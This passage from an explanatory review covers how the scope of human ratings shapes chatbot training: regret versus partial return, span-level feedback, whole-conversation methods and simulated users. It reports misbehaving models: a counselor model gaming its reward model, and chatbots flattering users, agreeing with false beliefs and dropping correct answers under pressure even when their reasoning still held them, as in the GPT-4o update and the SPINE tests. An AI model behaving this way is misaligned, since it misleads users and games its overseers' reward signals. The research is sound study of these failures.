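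Comparing whole attempts avoids having to choose between the partial return and regret accounts. If two attempts start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, raters have nothing to guess, and both accounts predict the same choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated raters, compares whole attempts for this kind of reason. It also acknowledges the usual drawback of rating longer stretches of behavior, which is that it is harder to assign credit to individual actions.

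### One reply as a fragment

In chatbot training, the fragment is usually a single reply. If raters judge by partial return, ratings of single replies contain no information about how much later rewards should count, because each fragment has only one reward. Knox and colleagues therefore find InstructGPT's horizon of one reply hard to justify on that assumption. If raters judge by regret, however, they have already considered how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, so a chatbot that gives the highest-scoring reply each time doesn't need to look further ahead.

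This works only as well as raters can foresee those effects. People who play the delivery game know its rules and can see the whole map, but a contractor who reads one exchange between a stranger and a chatbot knows far less. In the dialogue experiment described earlier, raters changed more than half of their scores after reading just the user's next message.

Some newer methods include raters' expectations in the formula. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to models that reason before they answer, on the grounds that people judge an unfinished attempt by imagining how it will continue. *SP3O* (2026) uses a formula intermediate between partial return and regret. It allows for raters who extrapolate from a fragment, but makes fewer assumptions about them than regret does.

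### Training raters to fit the formula

Developers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, returned to the delivery game and tried to steer people toward one account or the other. In the table, "better" and "worse" mean that the learned rewards led to near-perfect driving more or less often than rewards learned from people who had not been steered.

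| What the researchers did | Steering toward partial return | Steering toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's partial return or regret | Choices shifted, rewards better | Choices shifted, rewards better |
| Taught people to calculate it | Choices shifted, rewards worse | Choices shifted, rewards better |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | Choices shifted, rewards better | No shift, rewards better |
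| Changed the wording of the question | Small shift, rewards better | No reliable shift, rewards better |

The first method wouldn't work in practice, because it requires the true rewards that the ratings are supposed to reveal. It was tested with about 40 people in each group, while the other methods had only nine or ten, so the results for those methods are less certain. The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices in the new game already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return.

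Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. When some people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", their choices moved slightly but reliably toward partial return. But the effects of wording are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider a route's outcome moved their choices significantly toward regret, which ignores luck. The developer's question can therefore change how far raters look beyond the slice they are shown.

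### Marking parts of a text

Raters can also judge fragments of text, such as phrases and sentences. In most work on these ratings, however, the rater reads the whole reply before marking a part of it, so the rating covers less than the slice the rater saw.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first tested this idea with a model as the rater. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text without becoming offensive, and used a toxicity detector to provide the reward. One version received a single score for each finished text, while the other received a score after every sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the text's toxicity. Average toxicity, measured on the worst of four attempts, fell from 0.19 to 0.13 with the single score and to 0.08 with sentence scores.

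The sentence scores add up to the score for the finished text, apart from a constant, so both versions rewarded the same quality. The version that scored each sentence probably did better because the reward came right after the sentence responsible for it.

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues asked people to mark faults in paragraph-length answers to factual questions. Raters marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and sentences that were false or unsupported. They also noted whether the whole answer left anything out. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to detect each of these three kinds of fault. For comparison, the same group of people chose between whole answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

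The system trained on marked faults made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Its lead was smaller when people judged overall quality, where they preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the other system's in 24.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from separating the kinds of fault rather than from locating them, because judging completeness alone seems easier than judging everything at once. The reward model for completeness predicted people's comparisons 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the reward model for overall preference.

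Raters can also explain what is wrong with each part they mark. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers and give their reasons. The model that had written the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, then revised the disliked parts one at a time. Each revision was paired with the version before it and labeled as the preferred one. Marking two answers took only 9% longer than choosing between them.

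The model trained on these revisions reached an Elo rating of 1634 in human comparisons, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers, which implies it would win about 73% of the time. But the test used only 40 prompts, and within the margin of error the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 250 points. Training on just the original and the final revision did almost as well, at 1612, so most of the benefit seems to come from the comments and the rewriting, and training on each small change seems to add little.

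The size of a fragment also matters. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that scoring sentences beat scoring whole replies by 2.7% on average on a standard test of reward models. Scoring smaller fragments can cause problems. In an example from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), a reward model that scored individual tokens (words or pieces of words) kept giving high rewards to repeated parts of a sentence, while one that scored longer, meaningful segments gave the repetitions low rewards.

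### Faults that no fragment contains

An answer can leave out half of what the user needs without containing a bad sentence, so Wu and colleagues let raters report missing information only for the answer as a whole. When the researchers removed the reward based on these reports and kept the two for phrases and sentences, the system wrote concise, factual answers that left out relevant information.

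The rewards also conflicted with each other. Doubling the weight on relevance, from 0.2 to 0.4, cut the average answer from about 110 tokens to 75 and made answers less complete and less accurate. A person who compares two whole answers makes this trade-off as part of the judgment, but developers who divide the judgment into separate rewards have to choose the weights themselves.

Contradictions are hard to pin on one sentence. Suppose an answer recommends taking a medicine with food and later recommends taking it on an empty stomach. Either sentence might be fine without the other, so a rater who knows only that they conflict can't tell which one to mark. Correcting one part at a time can also create inconsistencies. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that their half-revised answers may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and therefore worse than the originals, even though they train the model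 as if every revision were an improvement.

A rater who marks individual phrases can sometimes penalize an omission by marking down what the text included instead. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o highlights good and poor phrases in summaries of online posts, and is told to count a phrase as poor if something more important could have taken its place. GPT-4o can do this because it also sees the original post, since the summary alone wouldn't show what was missing.

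## Does rating whole conversations train a different AI from rating single turns?

A clarifying question often looks worse than an answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. One reply gives a finished program, and another asks which splitting method the user wants and how the program should handle errors. A rater who sees only the two replies may well pick the program.

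In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared two replies to a request for a program, one that wrote the program immediately and one that asked questions first. They then continued both conversations with a simulated user. The immediate program changed the text to lowercase and deleted common words such as "the", which the user hadn't asked for, and it was still wrong after the user objected. The questions led to a program that passed every test. When a model judge scored only the two replies for helpfulness, it gave the immediate program a higher score, but scores that included the next two or three turns were much higher for the questions.

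Several teams have trained chatbots to test whether this difference in ratings changes their behavior. It often did, and in some tests training on whole conversations produced a clearly better chatbot, but the advantage could disappear when the simulated users were unrealistic. No person rated whole conversations for training in any of these experiments. Language models did most of the rating and also played the users.

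### Comparing complete conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, propose that raters compare two complete conversations instead of two replies. They point out that a chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but may do better to ask for details when it knows too little. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response.

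A verdict on two complete conversations doesn't give any single reply a score. The training method therefore estimates how likely a conversation is to win if the chatbot gives reply y at point x:

Q(x, y) = E[P(finished conversation beats π′) − α × drift]

Here π′ is a version of the chatbot used for comparison, and P is the probability that a rater prefers the finished conversation to one held by π′. E is the average over the ways the conversation could continue after y. Drift measures how far the chatbot's behavior from point x onward strays from its original behavior, and α sets the penalty for straying.

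The comparison chatbot, π′, starts again from the first message. A reply therefore gets a high value only if it leads to a better conversation than the chatbot could have had by taking a different path from the beginning. During training, π′ is the current version of the chatbot being trained, so the chatbot is compared with itself.

Shani and colleagues call the method multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO). They prove that an idealized version converges to a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time, once the penalty is counted. That chatbot gives each reply with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(Q/α). The solution for single replies has the same form, with the reward in place of Q. Suppose Q is 0.70 for asking a question and 0.45 for answering at once, and α is 0.1. The odds of asking rather than answering then rise by a factor of e^2.5, or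 about 12. A chatbot that originally answered twelve times as often as it asked would now do each about equally often.

The team also tested a more familiar method, multi-turn RLHF. It trains an ordinary reward model on comparisons of complete conversations, then trains the chatbot to earn a high score from that model by the end of the conversation.

### A teacher and a simulated student

To test these methods, the researchers had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write conversations between a teacher and a student about topics such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. Each student liked to learn in a particular way, for example through hands-on activities, and might become anxious, bored or rude if taught differently. The teacher didn't know the student's preference in advance and often had a different one. The researchers used these conversations to train two small language models, one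 to play the teacher and one to play the student, and then trained the teacher model further.

Gemini Ultra also acted as the rater. It compared conversations by how clearly and enthusiastically the teacher presented the topic and how free the student felt to ask questions and disagree. Its instructions listed qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", so the higher-rated teacher hadn't necessarily taught the student more.

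The researchers compared whole-conversation training with two baselines that adjusted one reply at a time. In the prediction baseline, Gemini read the conversation so far and two possible replies, and judged which reply would lead to a better interaction. In the playout baseline, the conversation continued to its end from each reply, and the rater compared the two results. The table shows how often a smaller judge model, Flan-T5 XL, preferred each trained teacher to the prediction baseline. The figures are averages over three training runs of each method.

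| Training method | What the rater compared | Optimization horizon | Wins against prediction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout baseline | Two conversations continued from different replies | One reply | 48.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | Two complete conversations | Whole conversation | 60.1% |
| MTPO-τ | Two complete conversations | Whole conversation | 64.6% |

MTPO-τ is a variant in which the teacher competes as a blend of its current and original versions. This keeps the two conversations in each comparison from becoming too similar.

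When Gemini Ultra judged the finished teachers, the gaps were sometimes much larger. At 3 billion parameters, it rated the teacher trained with multi-turn RLHF above the prediction baseline 82% of the time, and at 770 million, it rated the one trained with MTPO-τ above that baseline 72% of the time.

At the smaller size, MTPO-τ also beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time, so some of its lead comes from its algorithm. Apart from training on whole conversations, multi-turn RLHF is more similar to the prediction baseline, and it beat that baseline only 55% of the time. The benefit of training on whole conversations therefore ranged from slight to large, and two model sizes are too few to show whether it grows with scale. Gemini also supplied the training preferences, so its verdicts measure how well the models learned to match its preferences. Shani and colleagues consider that the right goal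 for their experiment, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the same teachers.

### Why did training on whole conversations help?

Shani and colleagues suggest that raters can't foresee how one reply will affect an entire conversation, so their predictions produce an inaccurate reward model. The playout baseline tests this idea, because its rater saw both options played out and didn't have to predict anything. If poor foresight were the main problem, this should have helped, but the resulting teacher won only 48.5% of comparisons with the prediction baseline, and 49% when both used a different training algorithm. Playouts are noisy, however, so if the researchers continued each conversation only once, luck in the later turns could have hidden a real benefit.

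They also suggest that estimates of a reply's value go out of date. A clarifying question helps only if the chatbot uses the answer well. Early in training, it may ask what kind of lesson the student likes and then lecture anyway, so playouts make the question look useless. The question becomes valuable once the chatbot learns to adapt, but training still uses the old, low ratings. Whole-conversation training avoids some of this problem by generating new conversations with the current chatbot. The results fit this explanation, although a direct test would repeat the playouts as the chatbot changed.

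Their remaining explanation is that single-reply comparisons only cover replies to the same conversation history. If a teacher has already annoyed a student, a rater can pick the better apology, but that choice doesn't show how either conversation ranks against one in which the teacher never annoyed the student. Whole-conversation ratings allow that comparison. The experiment can't separate this advantage from that of up-to-date conversations, because each multi-turn method had both.

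In the playout baseline, the rater saw more of the conversation, but training still optimized one reply at a time. This brought no measurable gain. Results improved when the researchers also optimized over multiple replies. For this rater and task, the longer optimization horizon seems to have mattered more than showing the rater more of the conversation, though a longer horizon can also reward a chatbot for influencing its user.

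### Which reply earned the score?

When a conversation with ten replies gets a single score, it is hard to tell how much each reply contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO, a common training algorithm, generates a group of conversations and compares each score with the group's average. If the average is 6 and one conversation scores 8, all ten replies in that conversation get the same credit of +2. A later reply that ignored what the user had said could therefore get as much credit as the clarifying question that made the conversation succeed.

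Useful replies appear more often in successful conversations, so these errors tend to cancel out over many examples. But this can take a lot of data. If ten replies contribute equally and independently to a conversation's score, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores.

Shani and colleagues reduced the problem by training another model to forecast, at each point, how the conversation would turn out. If it forecasts a 50% chance of winning before the teacher asks a question and 60% after the student answers, the question gets credit for the increase. In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer learned to bargain from comparisons of complete conversations and reached an average price score of 58.6, against 58.4 for a dealer trained directly on sale prices. Such comparisons can evidently contain enough information to teach a strategy, at least when the goal is as simple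 as a price.

Long conversations make such forecasts harder. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, developed a method for emotional support that doesn't need them. A judge model represents a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions: being understood, receiving emotional support and getting active help. The distance from that point to the origin is:

φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

A distance of 0 means the chatbot has fully met the user's needs. The reward for each reply is the amount by which it shortens the distance, r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t. The method also adds up the progress from that reply to the end of the conversation, to count benefits that appear later.

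Suppose a distressed user starts at a distance of 10. In one conversation, the chatbot asks what happened, which leaves the distance at 10, and then uses the answer to lower it to 4. In another, it offers general reassurance twice, lowering the distance first to 8 and then to 7.

| First reply | Immediate progress | Progress by the end, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened | 0 | 6 |
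| Offers reassurance | 2 | 3 |

The reassurance scores higher on immediate progress, but the question scores higher on progress by the end. MICA uses a weighted average of the two measures. Before averaging, it puts them on comparable scales by comparing a reply's long-run progress with that of other replies at the same turn, and its immediate progress with that of all replies in the group. The immediate part gives quick feedback on each reply, while the long-run part prevents the chatbot from considering only the next moment.

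On a test of long supportive conversations, the model Qwen3-32B scored 68.9 before this training. Training with GRPO, which used one reward for each whole conversation, raised the score to 73.6. Another standard algorithm, using the turn-by-turn progress measure, raised it to 78.3, and MICA raised it to 84.2. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter model improved from 53.5 to 56.8 with GRPO and to 68.4 with MICA.

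These results favor more detailed feedback over a single rating at the end, provided that the training algorithm also counts later effects. But models simulated the users and scored their emotional needs, and the main test measured progress in the same way as the training. The larger model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional understanding. No distressed person took part, so the experiments don't show whether people feel better as the distance shrinks.

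### Scoring a reply by its possible futures

*CollabLLM* assigns credit by branching the conversation at one reply. A simulated user continues the conversation from that point, and the method scores the reply by the average quality of the resulting conversations:

score(reply) = average of [task success + interactivity − length cost]

Task success might mean that the final program passes its tests. A model judge rates interactivity, and the length penalty discourages replies that make the user read or write too much. The simulated user knows the goal, but the chatbot has to discover it. Alternative replies all follow the same earlier conversation, so differences in their average scores reflect what each reply led to.

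To test the effect of looking ahead, Wu and colleagues trained versions of the chatbot with the same reward formula but with zero, one, two or three simulated future turns. On a document-editing task, the versions trained with simulated future turns produced documents closer to the target, used fewer words and scored higher for interactivity. Training still adjusted each reply by that reply's own score, so the wider slice changed the chatbot while the horizon stayed the same.

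This seems to conflict with the teacher-student experiment, where playing out both options brought no gain. One difference is that the rater in the prediction baseline was told to think about where each reply would lead. In the *CollabLLM* versions that didn't look ahead, replies were scored only on what they had already achieved, so a question got no credit for helping to complete the task later. Asking a rater to think ahead may provide some of the benefit of showing what happens next. Some versions of CollabLLM also simulated new continuations of the conversation as the chatbot changed, which would keep the scores from going out of date.

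The training made the chatbot ask more clarifying questions, including unnecessary ones. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of question rose from 53% to 63%. A user whose requests are usually clear could still find the trained chatbot more annoying.

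In a study of 201 people writing documents with a chatbot, those who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. A third group used the original model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. Some CollabLLM users said its questions made them think, while others complained that it asked for information they had already given. Nobody used a chatbot trained on ratings of single replies, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from training the model to consider later turns.

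### Gaming the reward over several turns

Training over several turns doesn't correct a flawed reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They checked progress with MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations.

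Training began with single replies. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that started with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and a rater who sees only one can't know that most of the others begin the same way.

The researchers also trained the counselor on conversations with a simulated patient that lasted up to four replies. The reward model's input then included the counselor's earlier replies, so it could penalize repetition. But the reward again kept rising while the MindEval score improved at first and then declined. The counselor still exploited some of the patterns found in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once or asking the patient to choose between two options. A habit of asking questions can therefore be a way of gaming the reward as well as a sign of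 attention to the user.

However, this experiment didn't test ratings of whole conversations. The reward model scored each reply in light of the messages before it, and the training algorithm used the average of those scores across the whole conversation.

Baldo and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward during training. Every five training steps, a language model searched a sample of replies for bad habits the reward model seemed to encourage. It could then add a new penalty to a list, and a judge model checked every later reply against that list. With these penalties, the counselor trained on single replies finished with a MindEval score of 3.80, and the one trained over several turns also kept a high score. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the bad habits didn't work, because the counselor found mostly different habits to exploit.

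### Real users and simulated ones

Training on whole conversations requires someone to play the user, and language models are much cheaper than people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user matters. In one version, the assistant talked for up to five turns with a model told to play a user. In another, it talked with a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two judge models then scored the whole conversation.

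For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant on single replies. They cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the assistant write the next reply. The judges, scoring rules and training algorithm were the same. This assistant learned from what real people had written, but its training didn't account for how its replies might affect later turns.

Rating single replies worked better than rating whole conversations with an unrealistic simulated user. On 1,024 tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained on single replies won 57% to 63% of comparisons with assistants trained on conversations with models playing the user. It won 49% against the assistant trained with a more realistic user simulator, effectively a tie.

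That test favors training on single replies, because the assistant writes only the last reply in a fixed conversation and so can't change the outcome by asking a clarifying question earlier. When the assistants held full conversations with various simulated users, the one trained with the realistic simulator scored about one to two points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on single replies.

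Suh and colleagues also asked 283 people to write texts with two assistants shown side by side. The assistant trained with a role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original model, so training made no detectable difference to people's preferences. The one trained with the realistic simulator won 58.1%. Participants chose between replies at every turn, so a clarifying question could win only if it looked better immediately. The study shows that realistic simulated users improve whole-conversation training, but it didn't include the assistant trained on single replies, so only the model judges compared the two kinds of training directly.

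Models that play the user write neat, cooperative messages and almost never end the conversation, whereas real users are vague, change direction and leave. An assistant trained only with simulated users may learn to ask a series of questions that a real person wouldn't stay to answer.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured the differences between people and simulated users more closely. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment playing each person, based on their background and stated preferences. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the people did, but picked the same favorite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o instead ranked the person's actual conversations, it matched their favorite 40% of the time.

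Simulated users can therefore be good enough to compare chatbots on average but unreliable for judging whether a particular conversation served a particular person. Training on whole conversations depends on those individual judgments. The simulated users also favored whichever chatbot came first in their list, ranking it best in 45% of cases, which would add a large error to any preference data they produced.

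Simulated users were also more sycophantic than people, meaning that they praised or agreed with the chatbot too readily. On a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged 3.41 for sycophancy, while people averaged 1.18. In conversations with people, when one side became more flattering, the other usually did too in its next message. With simulated users, the chatbot became less flattering after the user became more so. Kirk and colleagues used a fairly simple simulator, and newer ones may behave more like people. But a chatbot trained with simulated users like these could learn to handle conversations in which flattery subsides, and then be used by real people, with whom flattery tends to escalate.

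## How does a rating of the moment produce sycophancy?

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them, or agreeing with them, at the expense of the truth or their interests. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate, but problems arise when a rater can't tell whether they are right.

Suppose a user writes that they skipped their sister's wedding because she chose the date without asking them, and asks whether that was fair. One reply says they were right to stand up for themselves. Another acknowledges the hurt and asks how the sister would describe what happened. The rater sees only the message and the two replies, not the sister's account or whether the siblings are speaking a year later. On that evidence, the first reply looks kind and the second a little evasive, so slightly more than half of raters might choose the first.

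As in the example about quitting a job, the reward model can extend this slight preference to new subjects, and training can turn it into a strong habit. Researchers have tested most of these steps, though usually one at a time.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. People had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired replies on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices 71% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

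Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, though it was not always the top one. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a reply. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to compare a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why with one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers couldn't search the internet or use other fact-checking tools. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, it rated the agreeing reply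 higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe unusually persuasive falsehoods.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted agreement from sycophancy in three sets of human preferences. It used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

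| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers judging as if they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter. But a reward model trained on many such cases could still learn to reward agreement in general.

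The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. In Chatbot Arena, when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Raters in all three chose between replies without knowing what the replies would lead to, so the slice of behavior they saw can't explain the difference by itself. Who the raters are and what they think they have been asked to judge also matter.

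One possible reason is that people who rate replies to their own questions may share the mistakes in those questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such ratings produce more sycophantic chatbots than ratings by strangers. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

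### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, and human raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. By the formula in the first section, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the original model.

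| τ | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

These percentages are invented. The result also depends on the starting point. With τ = 0.1, a chatbot that agreed 1% of the time would rise to just 7%. A model that reliably gives the right answer produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

Real chatbots can agree or disagree in many ways, with a different reward for each. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given false belief, training increases agreement exactly when:

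average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing replies > average of e^(r/τ) over correcting replies

Here r is a reply's reward, and each average counts replies in proportion to how often the original model gives them. When training changes the model only slightly, the condition becomes simpler: agreement increases if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. That in turn depends on the raters. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when B is positive:

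B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

The average covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, and P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. B depends on how strongly raters favor each reply, so raters can prefer the agreeing reply in most comparisons even when agreeing replies have the lower average reward.

For example, suppose a chatbot has one way of correcting the user and ten equally common ways of agreeing. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is so gushing that only 5% of raters choose it over the correction. B is then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so very gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with τ = 0.1, agreement rises from 20% to 63%, because training almost eliminates the gushing reply and makes the other nine much more common. Raters who reject crude flattery can therefore end up with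 a chatbot that flatters more often and more subtly.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more replies, agreement became more common on the prompts where its average reward was higher and less common on the rest.

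The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. This may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got from Claude 2's reward model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on arguments the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

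Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the last steps more directly, with a language model as the rater. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that prioritized that value and one with a judge that prioritized its opposite.

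After 10 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the first group agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values. The researchers had looked for values that would make a judge favor sycophancy, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that training can enlarge a judge's bias toward agreement, but not how often ordinary scoring guides contain such a bias. It also changed the judge's instructions, not the slice of behavior the judge saw.

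In principle, a developer could cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising. In the 55–45 example it is 0.20, equal to the reward gap. But the developer must know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement. In the quarrel over the wedding, the developer would still need to find out what the sister thinks.

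### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update added thumbs ratings to the reward, changed how the model handled memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is a rating of the moment because a user can give it right after reading a reply and before acting on it. Users know their own circumstances better than any contractor does, but they are also judging answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspect encourages agreement.

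OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Such tests measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. These measures relied largely on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal, so they were poorly suited to exposing its flaws. Some expert testers, who talked with the model at length, said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the company's launch tests measured. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

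By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

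OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, contains little about that promise. The company announced that it would test for sycophancy before launches and let behavior problems block a release even when user trials went well. It didn't describe how it would measure long-term satisfaction or turn it into a reward.

OpenAI did not describe, in either account, an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. Its explanation fits the mechanism well, but how much user ratings were to blame remains the company's own estimate.

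Memory may be partly responsible, since OpenAI had seen cases in which it made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a short profile of a fictional user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The models received no further training during the test, so information about the user can increase sycophancy without any new ratings.

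### Later in the conversation

A chatbot can answer correctly at first and give in after the user objects. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (September 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and the model replied to each. A language model judged the transcripts. In one scenario, a person anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to help justify manipulating test data.

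In the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only 6% of the failures the judge cited were in the first of the five replies, compared with the 20% expected if failures were spread evenly. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user had offered no new evidence. However, the scenarios were written so that pressure would build, and ordinary users may press less hard.

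In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued each conversation for up to 25 turns. Their simulated user held a false belief, never gave it up and had to find a new argument each time. They counted a conversation as a collapse when the chatbot asserted the false belief as its own view. The table gives the results for four commercial models on 100 questions that contained a factual error.

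| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These are running totals, so they couldn't have fallen as the conversations got longer. They also include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. Even so, a five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses. The models collapsed less often on questions that took a stereotype for granted, but GPT-5.6 Terra's rate still rose from zero within five turns to 20% within 25.

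Among models whose written reasoning was available, Tang and colleagues found that the correct position still appeared in that reasoning at the moment of collapse in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these collapses.

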